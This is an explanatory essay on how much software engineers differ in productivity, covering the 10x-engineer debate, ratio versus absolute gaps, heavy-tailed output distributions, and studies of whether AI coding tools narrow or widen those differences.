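# Differences in software engineers' productivity and how AI coding tools change them

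## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Software engineers differ in how much useful work they produce, and people in the industry have argued for decades about how large the differences are. Many believe that a few engineers produce far more than the rest, and some say that the weakest engineers reduce their teams' total output. Since 2022 engineers have also had AI tools that write code, which raises the question of whether these tools narrow or widen the gap between weak and strong engineers.

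### Three claims and a rival

A May 2026 blog post, *AI makes weak engineers less harmful*, covers most of the dispute in a few paragraphs. Its author, Sean Goedecke, who works at the code-hosting company GitHub, argued that engineering ability is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a bell curve, so a few people can account for much of the total. He also argued that the weakest engineers are often net-negative, which means their colleagues put more effort into reviewing, repairing and coordinating their work than it is worth. Finally, he argued that AI has "raised the floor for weak engineers", so that their worst work, which used to be hopeless, is now flawed but functional.

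Any of these could be true without the others. A profession could have a few stars and nobody who does net harm, or the reverse. A tool could make the weakest engineers more productive however productivity varies among the rest.

Goedecke offers little evidence. He acknowledges in a footnote that he doesn't currently work with many incompetent people, and that much of the post rests on past experience and conversations with other engineers. He also concedes there that many apparently weak engineers are just out of their comfort zone. This matters because if weakness depends on the match between a person and a task, a study that sorts people into weak and strong once and keeps those labels throughout is testing a somewhat different claim from his.

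The rival view is that AI mainly helps people who are already good engineers. Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Vibe engineering* that "AI tools amplify existing expertise." He reasoned that agents do best in projects with thorough tests, written plans, good documentation and careful review, and that senior engineers already work this way. In *The elephant in the room*, Josh Comeau (2026) gave the example of Matt Perry, who wrote the web animation library Motion. Perry set out to resolve 60 reported issues in one quarter and, with AI, resolved 160. Comeau also observed that beginners on a forum for people who build software by prompting alone often reach a first working version and then get stuck.

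One famous expert and some forum posts don't establish a pattern. LeadDev reported larger data from the analytics firm GitClear, which suggest that the heaviest AI users were already out-producing their peers the year before. Those data would fit either amplification or a selection effect, which is a difference between a tool's users and non-users that existed before the users adopted it.

The two views are compatible, and some people hold both. In a later post, *LLMs reward expertise*, Goedecke argued that someone who knows a codebase can get far more out of the same large language model (the kind of AI system behind these tools) than a stranger to it can, though the stranger still gets something. Willison (2026) passed on a version of the floor claim by quoting a summary of a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, according to which AI gets junior engineers past an early "net-negative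 phase" faster. The disagreement is therefore about how much weak engineers gain, how much strong engineers gain, and how the gap between them changes.

### From task to release

Answering that requires something to count, and the options come from the stages of making software. Suppose a customer reports that an invoice shows the wrong tax. Someone on the team describes the problem in an issue tracker, and an engineer takes it on. The engineer edits the files on a branch, which is a separate copy of the code, and saves the work as one or more commits, each a described and reversible change. When the fix seems complete, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to check before it joins the main code. In code review, another engineer reads the changes and may ask for revisions before merging them. Later the team packages the merged work as a release, with a version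 number and a list of changes.

AI tools have entered this chain at progressively later points. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, sorts the tools into three generations.

Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests code while the engineer types, and the engineer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Interactive agents followed in early 2025. Here the engineer describes a task in words, and the agent finds its way around the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and revises its work, while the engineer watches and approves. Autonomous agents work without that supervision. With the one GitHub launched in May 2025, an engineer assigns an issue to the agent much as one would to a colleague. The agent then does the work on a remote machine and submits a draft pull request.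 The boundary between the two kinds of agent has blurred, since products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way, and in practice the difference lies in how big the task is and how closely the engineer supervises. (Between autocomplete and agents came chatbots such as ChatGPT, from which engineers copied code by hand. Demirer and colleagues leave them out, because people use chatbots for so much besides code.)

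The generation of AI tool matters for the gap between engineers. Autocomplete speeds up typing for someone who must already know what to type, while an autonomous agent can produce an entire pull request for someone who couldn't have written it and may not have read it. A result about Copilot in 2022 is therefore weak evidence about agents in 2026, whether it showed the gap narrowing or widening.

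### Who counts as strong

Researchers who ask whether AI favors strong engineers have meant at least three different things by "strong".

One meaning is years of experience. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), a study of 160,097 developers published in *Science*, found that senior developers produced more with AI while early-career developers showed no significant benefit. *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* (Walsh) describes research at MIT's business school in which newer hires and junior staff gained most instead. Even years of experience must be measured by a proxy. The preprint by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) grouped developers by years of activity on GitHub, so a developer with twenty years of experience who had only recently opened an account would count as a beginner.

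Another is baseline output, what an engineer produced before adopting the tool. Demirer and colleagues split developers into four groups by their weekly commits before adoption, and found the largest percentage gains in the least active group. But low output on GitHub doesn't necessarily mean low ability, because the sample covers only public code and mixes full-time professionals with occasional contributors to public projects. An excellent engineer who works mostly on a company's private code can land in the least active group.

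The third is task expertise, or how well a person understands the problem at hand. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model rated the user's expertise in each session on a five-point scale. The ratings depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. They did not depend on job title, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce counts as an expert. Sessions with higher ratings succeeded more often.

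An engineer with fifteen years of experience might spend most of the week in meetings, make two commits on a Friday, and know the company's billing system better than anyone. She is strong by experience and weak by baseline output, and her task expertise is strong or weak depending on whether Friday's work involves billing. If AI doubles her commits, that increase supports "AI helps senior engineers most" in a dataset that groups engineers by experience and "AI helps low-output engineers most" in one that groups them by output, and neither result is wrong. The findings that Daniotti and colleagues and Walsh report, however, do conflict, because both concern something like seniority, so they need a different explanation.

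A single paper can also mix these meanings. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an early analysis of Copilot's usage records, reported that "less experienced" developers benefited more, but it defined them as developers whose activity was below the median, which is a measure of baseline output, not experience. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) adds another division, between a project's core and peripheral developers, but its summary of earlier work contrasts "core" developers with "junior" ones, as if both terms belonged to the same scale.

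In an older post, *What can strong engineers do that weak engineers can't?*, Goedecke defined talent differently, as the ability to do tasks that others cannot do in any amount of time, such as tracing a fault that arises only when several services interact. He also thinks weak engineers are more common in senior roles than in junior ones, because a senior candidate can talk in interviews about work that others did. If he is right, a study that equates strength with seniority will classify some of the weakest engineers, by his definition, as strong.

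### What each measure of output leaves out

Demirer and colleagues note that there is no consensus measure of productivity for software. Researchers therefore count whatever outputs are available from the different stages of production, whereas a reader can grade an essay and a customer can rate a support call.

Lines of code are easy to count but a poor guide to value. A good engineer may improve a program by deleting half of it, and agents tend to write more verbose code than people do. The engineer Charity Majors, quoted by Willison (2026), says that in 2025 lines of code went from being treasured to being "disposable and regenerable". Commits are a better measure, since each one is a change that somebody thought worth saving. But they vary enormously in size and difficulty, and a commit that breaks something and a colleague's commit that repairs it count as two units of output.

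Completed tasks come closer to what an employer wants, but counting them misses what happens afterwards. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had people build something with or without a coding agent and then extend their own code without one. The agents helped with the initial task but left people with a poorer understanding of the code, and so did not prepare them for the extension. A study that ended after the first task would have recorded only the gain. Anthropic's success rates have a similar limit, because the company cannot see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away.

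Releases are the measure closest to what users receive, but they are rare. Most developers ship none in a given week, and Demirer and colleagues had to drop most of their sample to study them. A release is also usually the work of a team, so it is a poor measure of any one member. It may also reach no users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents arrived to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet the total number of user ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise.

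The choice among these measures can affect the reported productivity gain more than anything else. In the same study, developers who adopted interactive agents went on to change 741% more lines of code, make 109% more commits and publish 20% more releases.

All four counts also have a defect that matters for Goedecke's argument, which is that they cannot fall below zero. If an engineer merges ten bad changes and three colleagues each lose a week as a result, the engineer is still credited with ten commits. Evidence about net-negative engineers therefore has to come from the time that other people spend because of their work.

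### Two ways to measure a gap

Even with a perfect measure of output, "the gap" between two engineers could mean two things. The ratio gap is the strong engineer's output divided by the weak engineer's, and the absolute gap is the strong engineer's output minus the weak engineer's. One can grow while the other shrinks.

| | Before AI | After AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak engineer's output | 2 | 4 | 100% |
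| Strong engineer's output | 20 | 25 | 25% |
| Ratio gap | 10 | 6.25 | |
| Absolute gap | 18 | 21 | |

The weak engineer's output doubled and the strong engineer's rose by a quarter, so AI looks like a leveller if the gains are measured in percentages. But the strong engineer already produced more, and the difference in how much work they produce grew by three units.

Suppose the weak engineer's output starts at $w$ and grows by a proportion $g$, and the strong engineer's starts at $s$ and grows by a proportion $h$, with all four numbers positive. The ratio gap shrinks whenever $g > h$. The absolute gap grows whenever $hs > gw$, which is the same as $g/h < s/w$. The absolute gap grows in the example because the weak engineer's percentage gain is only 4 times the strong engineer's, while the strong engineer started with 10 times the output. The weak engineer would have needed a gain of 250%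 just to keep the absolute gap at 18. The larger the initial ratio between two engineers' outputs, the larger the ratio between their percentage gains must be for the absolute gap to shrink. If output really is heavy-tailed, that initial ratio is very large for some pairs of engineers.

Published estimates are easy to misread for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues report the average of individual percentage changes. In their example, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another goes from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but the pair's total output rises by only about 11%. (Their footnote gives 5%, apparently because it divides the average increase by the pair's total output instead of their average output.) The ratio gap between the two developers falls from 100 to 55, while the absolute gap rises from 99 to 108 commits a week.

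The ratio of a strong engineer's productivity to a weak one's is meaningless when the weak engineer's productivity is below zero. Suppose AI raises a weak engineer from −3 to 1 and a strong one from 20 to 25. The absolute gap barely changes, from 23 to 24, but the ratio goes from about −6.7 to 25. A reader who saw only the second ratio would conclude that the weak engineer was doing badly, even though the team has stopped losing three units of work to him.

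## How much programmers differ on the same task

The most direct way to compare two programmers' productivity is to give them the same task and time them. Both produce the same output, so a programmer who needs a third of the time is three times as productive. Researchers have run such tests since the 1960s, and the popular idea of a "10x engineer", who does the work of ten, comes largely from the first one.

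### From 28:1 to 9.5:1

In 1966 Eugene Grant and Harold Sackman compared online and offline debugging. Twelve experienced professionals each designed and wrote a program to find the only way through a 20-by-20 maze. Six then debugged their programs online, at an interactive terminal, while the other six worked offline, handing in each run and waiting two hours for the result. The groups then swapped conditions and repeated the exercise with a program that calculated the value of algebraic expressions.

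Results varied more between programmers than between the two conditions. The slowest debugging took 170 hours and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28:1. Fred Brooks reported the results in *The Mythical Man-Month* as ratios averaging about 10:1. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The “10x engineer”* describes this as possibly one of the first mentions of the idea.

Lutz Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, went back to the raw data, which the better-known of the two original papers had left out. The 170 hours came from someone working offline and the 6 hours from someone working online, so the ratio mixes a difference between people with a difference between working conditions. Within a single condition, the largest ratio was 14:1. Three of the twelve had also ignored the recommended high-level language and written in assembly language, which spells out the machine's instructions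 one by one, and two of those three had the longest times of all. Without the assembly programmers the ratio falls to 9.5:1. (Prechelt's text links the 28:1 to the maze program, but his own table links it to the algebra program.)

Thomas Dickey had pointed out both mistakes in 1981, too late to stop the figure from spreading. In *Is There a 10x Gap Between Best and Average Programmers?*, the computing-education researcher Mark Guzdial quotes him as attributing a range of only 5:1 to the programmers themselves. Prechelt, however, thought the corrected data still justified talk of an "order of magnitude difference".

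### Why best-to-worst ratios grow

Even a correct best-to-worst ratio is a poor measure, because it depends on how many people take the test. An extra participant can raise the ratio by setting a new fastest or slowest time, but can never lower it.

The gap between the slowest and fastest programmers is much larger in bigger groups, even when the programmers are equally varied. Suppose that work times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that a typical programmer in the slower half takes twice as long as a typical one in the faster half. The slowest person will then typically take about 4 times as long as the fastest in a group of 7, 5 times in a group of 12, 13 times in a group of 100 and 23 times in a group of 500.

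Prechelt proposed two measures that avoid this. For one of them, $SF_{50}$, he split the participants into a slower and a faster half and divided the median time of the slower half by the median time of the faster half. For the other, $SF_{25}$, he did the same with the slowest and fastest quarters and ignored everyone in between. In percentiles of the work times,

$$SF_{50} = \frac{q_{75}}{q_{25}}, \qquad SF_{25} = \frac{q_{87.5}}{q_{12.5}}.$$

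He then collected 1,491 work times for 614 people from 61 experiments or parts of experiments. Some people had written programs, while others had tested, reviewed, modified or answered questions about existing ones. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter typically took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. The slowest person rarely took more than 10 times as long as the fastest, except when people had to write a program, the task on which they differed most. The 1966 data look unusual by comparison, with ratios between the slower and faster halves of 2.4 to 7.2.

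Prechelt's dataset probably understates the differences in industry somewhat, since most of the participants were computer science students with similar training. Many experiments also let people stop before their work was complete and correct, so some of the fast times reflect lower standards. But the result was similar in a 1984 field study, in which Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister had 166 professional developers from 35 organizations do the same task at their own workplaces. The ratio between the slower and faster halves was 1.9.

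Magne Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* combines four datasets covering 630 developers, nearly all of them professionals, and includes only solutions of acceptable quality. On average across 21 tasks, the more productive half of developers produced 2.44 times as much per hour as the other half, and a developer at the 90th percentile was about 4 times as productive as one at the 10th.

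A factor of 2, though far below 28, is large compared with most things that managers can change. Prechelt also compared the methods and tools that these experiments were designed to test. After he corrected for chance, only half of the experiments showed an effect on work time larger than 14%. Anyone testing a new tool therefore has to detect its effect against much larger differences between the people using it.

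### The dispute over tenfold

Steve McConnell, who wrote the programming handbook *Code Complete* and runs the training company Construx, is a prominent defender of the tenfold figure. In *What Does 10x Mean?*, he called it one of the most replicated results in software engineering research. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book on folklore in the field, replied that nobody had replicated it.

McConnell notes in *Origins of 10X* that the slowest finisher in DeMarco and Lister's study took 5.6 times as long as the fastest, but that about 10% of the programmers did not complete the assignment. The published ratio excludes these programmers, so it understates the differences an employer has to deal with.

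Ratios of completion times don't capture the difference between programmers who can solve a task and those who can't. In one of Jørgensen's datasets, 100 professionals from two offshoring companies attempted five short tasks, and only 15 produced an acceptable solution to the hardest. Among those 15, a developer at the 90th percentile was just 1.26 times as productive as one at the 10th. This was the smallest gap between finishers on any of the five tasks, even though 85 developers had failed. Goedecke calls this kind of difference in ability talent.

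McConnell went further in Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, suggesting that something like 10% of people in the field might contribute negative productivity. That doesn't follow from people failing an exercise, because someone who fails has produced nothing, which counts as zero, and the exercise doesn't measure whether that person would reduce a team's output.

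He also cites records from real projects at the Software Engineering Laboratory, where individual productivity varied by a factor of 8.8 on large projects and 21.6 on small ones. These figures have the advantage of coming from ordinary work, but people were doing different tasks, which must account for some of the variation.

Bossavit's strongest objection, as Guzdial reports it, is that the studies behind the tenfold figure don't measure the same thing. One timed how long people took to finish, and another counted the lines of code they wrote. An employer would want the time to be short but might not want more lines of code. Large ratios between programmers on different measures don't confirm the same result. Bossavit concluded that the tenfold claim is "not even wrong", and that the question of how variable programmers are "should be dissolved rather than answered".

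Even by McConnell's own account, his list of supporting citations includes fewer independent studies of individual programmers than it first appears to. Of the eight sources he gives besides the 1966 experiment, one is an article summarizing other people's studies, and one of the ratios it repeats is 28:1, presumably the 1966 figure. Two draw on the same laboratory's data. Another two study teams instead of individuals and give ratios of about 4 and 5.

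Most of the disagreement disappears once you specify which programmers are being compared. If the faster and slower halves of a group differ by a factor of 2, the best and worst will differ by a factor of 10 or more in any group of about a hundred, so McConnell's claim and Prechelt's are compatible. In the small groups that most people work in, the extremes are closer. Jørgensen asked 74 skilled developers to imagine seven colleagues doing the same task and to estimate from experience how much the fastest and slowest would differ. Their average answer was a factor of 4.27, close to the 4 that the lognormal calculation gives for a group of seven.

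A 10x engineer in the popular sense is ten times as productive as an average colleague, rather than the worst one. In the same calculation, the fastest of a hundred programmers is 13 times as fast as the slowest but only about 3.6 times as fast as the median. Fewer than one in 200,000 would be ten times as fast as the median. Nobody has timed enough people to know whether the curve is accurate that far out, but the experiments give no reason to expect such an engineer on every team or even in every company.

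### The same people on ten tasks

A single timed task can't show whether a programmer is slow or was having a bad day, but a series of tasks can. William Nichols, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, had data from a course the institute had taught for years, in which every student wrote the same ten programs and recorded how long each one took. In a 2019 study, which he summarized in *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), he analyzed the 494 students who wrote all ten programs in C. Most were working professionals, with 3.7 years of experience on average.

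In the Changelog interview *The 10x developer myth*, Nichols described the programs as an afternoon's work for a reasonably experienced programmer. They ranged, he said, from a linked list (a basic way of storing data) up to a statistical regression. Instructors supplied the algorithms so nobody needed special knowledge.

On a single program, the slowest student took as much as 55 times as long as the fastest. Over all ten programs, the slowest took about 17 times as long as the fastest, and half the students fell within a factor of 2 of one another. The totals vary less because good and bad luck partly cancel out across programs. When Nichols ranked the students from 1 to 494 on each program, an average student's ranks spanned 249 places. The same students were seldom the fastest or slowest each time, and even after ten programs he could say with confidence only that the top 5% belonged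 somewhere in the top 20%.

Nichols concluded that about half of the variation was between programmers and half was within each programmer, from one program to the next. Jørgensen reanalyzed the same 494 students, using the logarithm of productivity and adjusting for differences in difficulty between programs, and found that 37% of the variation was within each programmer. He found 36% in a separate group of 20 professionals. The lower estimate is probably better, because his method keeps a few extreme times from dominating the result.

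Luck on this scale makes single results unreliable, but it doesn't mean the lasting differences are small. If the lasting differences are lognormally distributed, Jørgensen's figures imply that removing luck lowers the ratio between the slower and faster halves from about 2.2 on one program to about 1.9. The fastest of 494 would still be about 17 times as fast as the slowest. Nichols's counts also suggest that some people are reliably fast, since 79 students never took longer than average on any of the ten programs. If results were pure luck and six in ten beat the average, only about three students would have done that.

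Nichols (2020), in *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, slightly overstates his findings when he says that some programmers "are not inherently exceedingly better than others". His evidence supports the narrower claim that the best programmers are not much faster than good ones on routine tasks, and that an employer must see a lot of their work to tell them apart.

He also found that most of the spread came from a few very slow results, not from exceptionally fast ones. In the interview he explained that there is a limit to how fast anyone can write a program but not to how slowly, and that some of the students were managers who hadn't programmed for a while. Sackman and his colleagues, whose experiment gave rise to the legend of the brilliant programmer, had noticed the same pattern in the 1960s. *No Silver Bullets* (Flournoy, Lee and Wu, 2025) quotes their warning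 that one poor performer can take as much time as 5, 10 or 20 good ones.

Jørgensen, using some of the same data, found the long tail among the most productive programmers. Both findings are right, because Nichols measured time and Jørgensen measured productivity, which is one divided by time. Suppose three programmers need 2, 4 and 8 hours for a task. The slowest is 4 hours from the middle and the fastest only 2, so the slowest stands out. In an eight-hour day, they would complete 4 tasks, 2 tasks and 1 task. The fastest stands out on this measure, at 2 tasks from the middle compared with 1 for the slowest. Jørgensen points out that a company paying for a fixed piece of work has more to gain from avoiding the slowest programmers. A company that hires someone for a fixed number of hours has more to gain from finding the fastest.

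### Variation at work

Measurements from real work are much noisier than those from a course. Flournoy and colleagues studied cycle time, the time from opening a ticket (an entry in an issue tracker) to closing it, for 11,398 people in 216 organizations during 2022. They calculated each person's median cycle time for each month, which gave 55,619 observations, and fitted a statistical model with separate terms for organizations and individuals.

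Their estimates imply that a developer at the slower quartile had cycle times about 2.4 times as long as one at the faster quartile in the same organization. This comparison assumes that the two were alike in the other respects the researchers measured, such as how many days a week they wrote code. A single developer's cycle times varied even more from month to month. In a typical organization, they were about four times as long in a month at the slower quartile as in one at the faster quartile. The researchers concluded that a month's average is a poor predictor of the same person's later cycle times.

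The 2.4 is not a reliable measure of differences in ability, even though it resembles the laboratory ratios. Cycle time includes time spent waiting for an answer or a reviewer, and teams differ in what they count as one ticket. Managers may also give their best engineers the hardest tickets, which would make those engineers look slow. The variation within each person is the more useful finding. One month's figures partly reflect luck, so some developers rated weak on them will do better the next month with or without a new tool.

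### What timed tasks leave out

In a study of 1,356 developers from the same course, faster programmers tended to introduce about as many defects as slower ones. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2021) correlated the number of lines a developer wrote per hour with the number of defects introduced while coding, for each combination of ten programs and five programming languages. The typical correlation was about zero.

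The result has limits because lines per hour is higher for wordy code, and the defect counts included only defects found during the exercise. A correct program that was hard to change would therefore have looked fine. According to Nichols, the instructors also told students to get each program running and not to worry about every edge case.

Shrikanth and colleagues also found that developers with at least three years of experience were, overall, neither faster nor less prone to defects than those with less, though the more experienced developers did work faster in Java and C++. Jørgensen found a weak tendency for more experienced people to be slower on the course's programs. Nichols suspected that companies had promoted some of the best programmers into management. A study that treats more experienced programmers as stronger is therefore hardly sorting them by speed.

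Timed tasks also don't measure whether a program is worth writing. ACCU's *Testing Testing 1 2* (2020) separates performance from productivity because a programmer can write programs faster than anybody else and still have zero productivity if the programs do nothing useful for the client. Programmers may differ most in how well they choose problems. Guzdial discusses a claim by Alan Eustace, then a vice president at Google, that a top engineer is worth at least 300 times the average. Eustace pointed to services such as Gmail that began with one person. Guzdial reads this as a claim about value, which may come from business insight, rather than coding speed. Eustace was also relying on successes he remembered, and no experiment has measured the difference.

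Even a well-defined problem can usually be solved in more than one way. *the 10x developer is not myth* (2013) argues that the best developers find solutions that would never occur to an average one, and compares ten average detectives with one Sherlock Holmes. Nichols's students had little chance to show this, because the course gave them the algorithms. There are hints of such differences in other work. Work times in some of Prechelt's groups had two peaks, perhaps because people chose between two methods, one better suited to the task. Jørgensen mentions a web project that one developer finished to a good standard in under a week, while others took weeks or months.

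If design matters this much, programmers should differ more on bigger tasks, which leave more room for choice, but the evidence conflicts. Jørgensen associates complex tasks with wider variation, partly because 16 carefully selected developers still differed a great deal on a project that took 41 hours on average. Prechelt found no such trend across his experiments and, if anything, found less variation on longer tasks. But he compared tasks by length, and a long task can still be routine.

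Finally, participants in these experiments work alone, so the tests can't measure the time teams spend coordinating. Guzdial points out that five mediocre programmers are no substitute for one who is five times as fast, because the five have to spend time communicating. The tests also can't measure how much programmers help each other. The engineer Jessica Kerr, cited in Industrial Logic's *managing programmers*, suggests that programmers should get more credit for making everyone on the team 20% more productive than for doing 20% more than their teammates. A programmer who helps the team in this way could easily come out average in a timed test.

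Companies that count individual output miss the same thing. *The Worst Programmer I Know* describes a bank that began scoring programmers by the story points (units of estimated work) each delivered. Tim Mackinnon was plainly unproductive by that measure, but the colleague who tells the story fought to keep him on the team.

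## Whether engineers' output is heavy-tailed, and why it might be

Timed tasks measure how long people take to produce the same output. At work, the output itself varies, and people who count papers, sales or commits often find that a few workers account for much of the total. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) repeats the popular examples that the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations over their careers as the other 90%, and that the top 1% of startup founders get 80% of the equity value. It describes such differences as important but often oversold. Whether engineers' output is similarly concentrated depends on how it is distributed, especially among the most productive engineers.

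### Three curves with the same middle

A normal distribution, or bell curve, arises when many small independent influences add up, and a lognormal arises when they multiply. In the upper tail of a power law, the share of people who produce more than $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$ for some constant $a$, so each doubling of $x$ reduces that share by the same factor.

Prechelt's twofold ratio between slower and faster programmers means that the 75th percentile is about twice the 25th. All three distributions can match that ratio, but they imply very different levels of output for the top engineers.

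| If the 75th percentile is twice the 25th | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from the top 10% | 19% | 22% | 43% |
| Share of output from the top 1% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 18% |
| 99th percentile divided by the median | 2.2 | 3.3 | 12 |
| People at ten times the median | effectively none | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 77 |

The lognormal column follows from one number, $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.674 standard deviations on either side of the middle, so

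$$\frac{q_{75}}{q_{25}} = e^{2 \times 0.674\,\sigma} = 2, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln 2}{1.349} \approx 0.51.$$

The 99th percentile lies 2.326 standard deviations above the median on a log scale, so it is $e^{2.326\,\sigma} \approx 3.3$ times the median. The 1st percentile is below the median by the same factor, so the 99th percentile is about 11 times the 1st. The same group of engineers can therefore show a twofold or a tenfold difference, depending on which percentiles are compared.

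The power law and the lognormal differ most in how many engineers they predict will produce ten times the median. Under the power law, a company with a few hundred engineers would employ several of them, while under the lognormal they would be extremely rare. You can't tell which curve is right from how much the middle half of a profession varies.

Samples of ordinary size rarely tell you either. Write $p(x)$ for the density, the height of the curve at output $x$, and $\alpha = a + 1$ for the exponent that researchers usually quote. Taking logarithms gives

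$$\text{power law: } \ln p = c - \alpha \ln x, \qquad \text{lognormal: } \ln p = c' - \ln x - \frac{(\ln x - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a parabola. A short stretch of a wide parabola looks straight, so to tell them apart you need data from far out in the tail, where there are very few people; a sample of 100 has only one person in its top 1%. The writer Gwern notes in *Leaky Pipelines* that people who fit power laws don't always check whether a lognormal would fit better, and sometimes it would.

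### Output as a product of skills

One reason to expect a lognormal distribution is a 1957 study by William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor. Shockley counted the papers and patents that staff at research laboratories produced. Most people had few and a handful had a great many, in a pattern close to lognormal.

Shockley suggested that publishing a paper means clearing a series of hurdles. The ecology blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* lists his eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognizing a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, having the determination to submit the paper, and persisting with any changes the journal wants. If a person clears hurdle $i$ with probability $p_i$, the rate of publication is proportional to the product

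$$P = p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_8.$$

If a person's output $P$ is the product of eight factors, someone who is 50% better than average at all eight will publish $1.5^8 \approx 26$ times as much as the average person. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\ln P = \ln p_1 + \dots + \ln p_8$. The sum of many independent quantities tends toward a normal distribution, so $P$ tends toward a lognormal one.

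The work between a customer's complaint and a release can be divided into eight steps: understanding the complaint, finding the fault, choosing a fix, writing it, testing it, explaining it to a reviewer, responding to the review and seeing the change through to users. An engineer who is very bad at any one of these will ship very little, however good they are at the rest.

In this model, small differences in skill are enough to produce the twofold ratio. If eight independent factors each have a standard deviation of $s$ on the logarithmic scale, then $\sigma = s\sqrt{8}$, and a $\sigma$ of 0.51 requires an $s$ of about 0.18. An engineer one standard deviation above the median on one factor is then about 20% better at it than the median engineer.

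But with differences that small, Shockley's 26-fold person would be vanishingly rare if the eight skills were independent, because only about one person in 80 would be 50% better at any given step, and the 26-fold person has to be 50% better at all eight. The skills are probably correlated, since someone who is good at finding faults is likely to be good at testing too, and correlation makes the extremes more common. If the eight skills were perfectly correlated, the same 20% differences would raise the ratio between the quartiles from 2 to about 7.

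A model with fewer skills can fit the same sort of data. In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, the physicist Clarence Zener (1968) used Shockley's figures for Los Alamos, where 161 people had published 258 papers in four years and more than a third had published none. He assumed that a person's output was the product of three independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from zero up to a maximum. The average of such a product is one eighth of its largest possible value, so the most productive person should have published about 8 times the average, or 13 papers. The predicted curve followed the data closely.

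Zener's curve is not lognormal, and would approach one only with many more factors. It also has a hard upper limit, whereas a lognormal has none. With 161 people, the data could not say much about who might lie beyond the thirteenth paper. (Zener was pleased with the number three, because he had long told students that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigor. Nothing in the fit identifies those as the factors.)

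Shockley did not test his explanation, and he also offered an unrelated one about how many ideas a mind can combine. Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Publish Your Observations!* praises him for publishing the data but dismisses his reasoning as speculation.

The hurdle model also makes individuals hard to rank, because an engineer's measured output depends heavily on who they work with. As a reader noted in the comments on the ecology post, collaborators can clear each other's hurdles. Suppose two engineers are each 50% better than average at four steps and 50% worse at the other four, with opposite strengths. Alone, each produces $1.5^4 \times 0.5^4$, or about a third of the average. If each does only the steps they are good at, the work gets done at about 26 times the average rate. Real teams shouldn't expect a gain that large, because they lose time handing work over.

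### Early success that compounds

The rival explanation, described in *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016), is that small initial differences compound into large ones because past success brings more chances to succeed. Large differences in output therefore don't require large differences in skill. In the paper's example, an American football team's best receiver can catch more passes the next season without getting any faster, because the quarterback throws to him more often after seeing his record.

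Something similar could easily happen in software. Suppose two equally able engineers join a company on the same day. The company assigns one to the payments team and the other to an internal tool that it soon cancels. The first learns a system that everybody depends on, so she gets the next important project, along with the authority to approve changes. If her output grows by 20% a year and his by 10%, after ten years she will produce 2.4 times as much as he does.

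Yearly growth factors multiply just as Shockley's hurdles do, so compounding can also produce a lognormal distribution. You therefore can't tell from the shape alone whether the people at the top were better or got a better start. Several readers of the ecology post proposed cumulative advantage as an alternative to the hurdle model. The post's author replied that Shockley had not considered this explanation, and that he himself hoped it was wrong because he found the hurdle model more encouraging.

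Employers have good reason to care whether high output comes from ability or circumstances. Shockley noticed that the best researchers might earn 50% to 100% more than average while producing ten times as much, and concluded that laboratories should pay whatever it takes to employ them. That works if the output comes from ability, which researchers bring to a new job, but those who were productive because of good projects, well-placed colleagues and authority leave most of those advantages behind.

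### The dispute over the bell curve

Researchers in human resources long assumed that performance follows a bell curve, and some removed or adjusted extreme performers to make the data fit. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) tested this assumption on 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They fitted a normal distribution and a Paretian (power-law) distribution to each sample and compared the errors.

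The bell curve underestimated the number of people at the top. It predicted that about 35 of 25,006 agricultural researchers would have ten or more articles in leading journals, but 460 did. It predicted that 13 members of the US House of Representatives would have served more than 13 terms, but 173 had. The power law fitted better in all 54 academic fields and all 42 entertainment samples, but in only 31 of the 42 samples of politicians.

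None of the samples was chosen to represent software engineers. The closest sample is 3,597 computer scientists who had published in one of their field's top five journals.

Almost any lopsided curve would also have fit the academic samples better than a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis found researchers through their articles, so everyone had at least one, and in most fields the typical author had exactly one. A distribution piled up against its lower limit can't look like a bell. The power law's average error for researchers was large by the usual standards of the test, but the bell curve's was nearly two billion times larger.

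Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme skew came from which people were studied and how their performance was measured. They set out seven conditions for drawing conclusions about performance. For example, the data should cover the full range of performers, compare similar jobs and count work over a fixed period. In data from workplaces, laboratories, sports and simulations, they found that measures that came closer to meeting the conditions fitted a normal distribution better.

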